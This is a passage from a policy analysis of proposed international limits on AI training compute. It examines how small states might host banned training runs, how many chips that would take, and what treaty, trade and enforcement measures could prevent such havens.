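An H100 can do about 2×10¹⁵ operations a second on 8-bit numbers. Large training runs fall short of that rate, so suppose the developer achieves half. Each chip then does 10¹⁵ operations a second, and 750 chips do 7.5×10¹⁷. They reach 10²⁴ operations in about 15 days and 10²² in under four hours.

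| Limit in FLOP | Who proposes or uses it | Time on 750 H100s | H100s needed to reach it in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | Scher and colleagues (monitoring) | 3.7 hours | 2 |
| 10²³ | Scher and colleagues (further training of old models) | 37 hours | 13 |
| 10²⁴ | Scher and colleagues (ban); Trager and colleagues | 15 days | about 130 |
| 10²⁵ | The campaign group PauseAI; the EU's AI Act, for extra duties | 5 months | about 1,300 |
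| 10²⁶ | Belfield | 4 years | about 13,000 |

Someone could break the proposed ban in about two weeks with 750 H100s, which would cost about $23 million at 2025 prices. The US BIS rule on renting to Chinese companies treats that quantity as minor, since it takes 758 H100s to trigger the rule. The roughly 800 chips that Malaysian customs seized in 2026 could also be enough to break the ban. They were a tiny fraction of the smuggling trade, but a single shipment that size could make a training limit fail.

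How easily outsiders could find a haven depends on where governments set the limit. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips and can probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and think that finding fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. A limit of 10²⁶ operations would therefore be hard to break in secret, since reaching it in three months takes about 13,000 chips. Reaching 10²⁴ in the same time takes only about 130, so with a limit that low almost any country could be a haven, and its own police and customs officers would have to find the chips.

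The 16-chip threshold also leaves a gap in the limits on further training of existing models. Scher and colleagues chose it partly because 16 H100s would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. But the same chips could reach the cap on further training in about ten weeks, and the draft does not require anyone to declare a cluster that small.

Reaching 10²⁴ would not make a haven's developer a world leader today, because the best models use far more compute. Without a limit, a company with 13,000 chips in a small country would fall further behind every year. Under a working limit, its competitors would have to stop at 10²⁴, and the company could train with a hundred times as much compute as any of them. A haven therefore becomes more valuable as other countries obey the limit more widely.

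Better algorithms would shrink the necessary cluster further. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the slowest rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ FLOP now would need about 1.1×10²³ in two years, which 16 H100s could supply in 80 days.

Scher and colleagues would try to prevent this by restricting research on better training methods and chips. But a country could then become a haven for researchers without hosting a large data centre. Barnett, a co-author of the Scher draft, warns that researchers might move to states that refuse to track them. Small governments would have to watch laboratories and job offers as well as warehouses, and many would find that harder to accept.

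### Why a government might host forbidden training

A host would keep most of the profit from a haven and bear only a small part of the risk. Suppose a country with a GDP of $400 billion could earn $2 billion a year from banned developers, and that their work carries a 1 in 5,000 chance each year of a disaster that would destroy half of every country's annual output. The expected annual loss is 0.01 per cent of GDP for each country, which is $40 million for the host and about $11 billion for the world. The host therefore gains at the expense of every other country.

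With these invented figures, a government that cared only about its own country would refuse the business if it put the risk above 1 in 100. According to Scher and colleagues, many experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction at around 10 per cent. A minister who believed a haven would add even one percentage point to that chance would have no financial reason to host one.

But if the developers would otherwise go to the country next door, turning them away hardly reduces the risk, and the host still loses $2 billion. Because of the same weakest-link problem, even a minister who sincerely fears AI could sign the lease.

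Companies would encourage this. Belfield recalls that in the 1990s the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention to protect its trade secrets. AI developers would have at least as much reason to object, since under the Scher draft anyone planning a training run above 10²² FLOP must give officials access to all the training code and data. Data-centre landlords, power companies and officials who had promised investment would probably side with them. A small country with no developers before the treaty could gain several as soon as other countries start enforcing it.

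### What might stop a haven

Belfield makes the strongest argument against the viability of havens, which is that supplier states would cut off their chips and any stockpile would soon be out of date. The point about stockpiles may not hold under a strict limit, because the Scher draft would restrict the research that makes new chips better. A stockpile of H100s would then stay useful until the chips wore out. Barnett also warns that states that expect a ban might buy up chips in advance. If a haven needs only 750 chips, a later embargo would come too late.

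Governments may also refuse to host dangerous training out of fear. Scher and colleagues expect most countries to join once they understand the danger. Some small states already express this concern. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, wrote in September 2026 that AI "must always remain under human control and oversight", according to AsiaOne's *AI holds huge promise, but humans must stay in control* (2026). But Singapore gave up nothing by saying this, and turning away a paying customer would be better evidence that it would refuse to host dangerous training.

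If fear is not enough, the great powers could use force or sanctions. Barnett thinks diplomatic and economic pressure, or the threat of force, might be enough to manage a few uncooperative states, but not if they hold many untracked chips. The nuclear record supports both points. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 members, but India, Pakistan and Israel built weapons outside it, and North Korea left it and kept building them despite UN sanctions. Four exceptions would be a good record for most treaties, but they are far too many if Scher and colleagues are right that a single state that built superintelligence would be as dangerous as a mass nuclear exchange.

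### Evidence from tax havens and shipping

Tax havens offer the best measurements of how business moves when only some countries enforce a rule. After the 2009 crackdown on tax havens, deposits shifted to havens without a treaty, and total deposits in havens did not fall. If AI developers behaved the same way, a training limit that a few countries refused to adopt would move the forbidden training to those countries instead of stopping it.

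Developers may move less than depositors did. A depositor can switch banks in a day, while a developer needs a building, power and chips that enforcing states can withhold. A tax haven also loses nothing when France collects less tax, whereas a country that hosts a dangerous model could be harmed by it. But governments can tolerate some tax evasion, while a training limit may have to work nearly every time.

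Governments can sometimes enforce a rule without the haven's help, as they have in shipping. Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands register more than two-fifths of the world's merchant tonnage, although their own companies own few of the ships. Owners choose these flags partly because they are cheap and the rules are light. Owners still fitted oil tankers with the required ballast tanks, because other countries' ports could detain a ship without them.

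The trade bar that Trager and colleagues propose would have a similar effect. A company that trained a model in a haven would want to sell it in large, rich markets, and certified states could keep it out. Scholefield and colleagues compare this to the EU's AI Act, which already keeps non-compliant AI systems off the European market. They also cite research finding that treaties work better when they concern trade or finance and include a means of enforcement.

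The comparison with shipping fails for anyone who doesn't need customers. A tanker has to enter a port to earn money, but an army could use a model at home, and a criminal could copy it. Barnett puts the weights of the largest open models at about one terabyte, which takes a little over two hours to send over a one-gigabit connection. Closing markets would therefore discourage commercial havens but do little about secret state projects, which are probably more dangerous.

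Slow cables between chips might, however, be a data centre's equivalent of the ballast tank. With the methods of 2025, training a large model requires chips to exchange far more data than running one does. Scher and colleagues suggest connecting chips with slow cables, which would let a host keep selling AI services but make large training runs impractical. An inspector can check a cable much more easily than a customer's code. The method would become less reliable if developers learned to train well over slow connections, which is one reason the draft restricts research on this.

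### When both great powers want the limit

A small state that enforces American export rules helps one great power against another. If Washington and Beijing both supported a training limit, a small state could enforce it without angering either, which would remove the risk of retaliation (q·T) from the inequality.

This would lead the hypothetical supplier state to enforce. Its cost of enforcing was 1.65 per cent of GDP, of which 1.2 percentage points was expected retaliation. Without the retaliation, the cost falls to 0.45 per cent, just below the gain of 0.5 per cent, so the state needs no new threat or reward. The change would probably matter most to the Netherlands and South Korea, which now worry about Beijing's response to each new control.

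The invented host's cost would fall from 1.2 to 0.9 per cent, still above its gain of 0.55, so it would abstain if nothing else changed. But a training limit should also cost it less business than an export rule, because it could keep Chinese customers that only ran finished models or trained small ones. If that halved the business it gave up, from 0.8 to 0.4, its total cost would be 0.5 and it would enforce. The cost of permanent inspectors could wipe out that margin of 0.05 points.

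H, the state's own gain in safety, may now also be above zero. Malaysia gains little security when Chinese companies lose access to chips, but a limit that prevented a worldwide disaster would protect Malaysians as much as Americans. Because the host's choice is close, even a small H could decide it. That gain would still depend on other countries enforcing the limit too, so a government would want evidence that its neighbours would do so before counting on the benefit.

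### If a great power stays out or leaves

All of this depends on both the United States and China taking part. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause without China would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the limit elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. Enforcement by small states would therefore matter little at first but become much more important later.

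If China stayed outside the regime, a training limit would look to small states much like today's export rules. China could punish states that enforced it and sell chips to those that did not, although Huawei has few to spare. If the United States stayed outside, the limit would not cover more than three-quarters of the world's compute, and small states could not make up for that. For now, the United States is the more likely of the two to stay out. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) quotes a September post in which President Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

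A great power could also join and then leave. Finke (2026) examines this in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, for an agreement that China and the NATO countries have signed and some weaker states have not. Finke pessimistically assumes that no member can switch off another's chips, so members stay in mainly to protect their reputations.

In Finke's example, an outsider that was far behind gets enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts to build a data centre for them. Members need time to leave the agreement and stay ahead. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so Finke recommends four months' notice of withdrawal. That is shorter than the notice in most of the 86 treaties that other researchers studied, at the 28th percentile. The Scher draft requires twelve months, during which a departing state would have to give up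 or disable its large clusters and advanced chip-making machines.

The four months make sense only if the limit is high. Finke assumes one about as large as a single American data centre's share of a current frontier run, so the outsider has to build a large facility. If the limit were 10²⁴ FLOP, a haven that already had 750 chips in a rented hall would finish a run of that size in 15 days, before any notice period could help. A low limit would need constant monitoring instead.

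A haven could also give members legal grounds to withdraw from the agreement. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sometimes allows a state to withdraw after an unforeseen, fundamental change of circumstances. Finke thinks a likely example would be an outsider gaining a realistic chance of overtaking the members. One small state's decision to host a developer could therefore end the training limit for all members.

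Hosts that had obeyed would be in a bad position if this happened, because they would have turned away customers and gathered their chips in a few declared buildings. Scher and colleagues recommend gathering chips this way partly because it makes them easier for other countries to disable. A great power could also protect a friendly haven without leaving the agreement. Under the Scher draft, a surprise inspection needs the consent of both the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of a country it wanted to shield.

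Finke prefers a limit with a fixed initial period, during which a new organisation would decide when AI development could safely resume. Any member could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances. An end date would make a host's sacrifice easier to defend in parliament. But Finke expects developers to prepare for the end of the period if they think nobody will renew the limit. In a host country, that would probably mean landlords building data halls to be ready when it expired.

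### Fairness and sovereignty

The Scher draft gives small states many duties but almost no voting power. Its governing council would begin with two members, the United States and China, which could add others or amend the agreement on their own. Other members could only make recommendations. A university in Brazil that wanted to train a model above 10²² FLOP, about a week's work for 16 H100s, would need written permission from an American and a Chinese inspector, both of whom would have to be on site.

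Belfield acknowledges that a chip agreement could attract the same criticism as the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which divides countries into those that may have a dangerous technology and those that may not. Belfield replies that American controls already restrict the whole world market, and an agreement would at least tell countries how to qualify for chips. This is a fair point for the five countries in BIS's November rule. Under the Scher draft, sales of AI chips to members would normally get approval, so a Malaysian cloud company could get chips more easily than it does now.

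The provisions on force are harder to defend. Any member with "credible evidence" of forbidden development could use force, and the council would review the attack afterwards. A finding against the attacker would need both the American and the Chinese vote, so either country could block a finding against itself. The draft does require attackers to try other means first when there is time, to publish their reasons and to stop once the threat is gone. These safeguards may not reassure a government that watched Iran strike data centres in the Gulf in 2026.

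Scher and colleagues would say that the danger justifies all this, and if they are right about the danger, it may. But strict terms can also make states less likely to comply. Finke argues that states are more likely to break an agreement that leaves them too little control over their own affairs. For a small state, the easiest way to break this one would be to search less thoroughly for undeclared chips.

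### Middle powers acting first

Some people involved in the British plan want countries other than the United States and China to take the lead. enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek summary of a Politico report, quotes one calling for something close to a "coalition of the willing". Another says success would be a huge victory for middle powers. Burnham will probably avoid any big move in Miami, where he takes over the G20 chair from Trump, and will start private talks aimed at a deal a year later. Few people know what form the compact would take, and Burnham would still need American and Chinese approval.

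The G20's record suggests that the compact will be voluntary. Turobov's *The G20's Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race* (2025) reports on a study of 71 G20 documents from 2016 to 2024, which found that the group never described AI as a race and kept its language cooperative through a pandemic and a war. The G20 adopted AI principles in 2019, but they were not binding, and cooperative language, though useful at a summit, would not persuade a landlord in Johor to turn away a tenant.

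Another difficulty is that Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and the UAE do not belong to the G20, although Indonesia, Brazil, Saudi Arabia and South Korea do. An agreement limited to G20 members would leave out Singapore and Malaysia, two of the places where enforcement matters most. Both could still sign it later, and Burnham has offered other countries the AI Security Institute's help in testing models. The institute has about eight times the budget of its American counterpart, according to Associated Press.

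Middle powers could not cap the most advanced training by themselves, since they have only about an eighth of the world's compute. But Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands make equipment and memory that a haven would eventually need, and the EU can close its large market to one. If they all agreed not to supply or buy from a haven, running one would be much less attractive, even without a treaty between the United States and China.

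They could also promise not to become havens, which would cost them least now. Hardly any of them has a developer training at the largest scale, so they would give up business that mostly does not exist yet. Once a limit was in force, the same promise would cost them whatever the banned developers were willing to pay.
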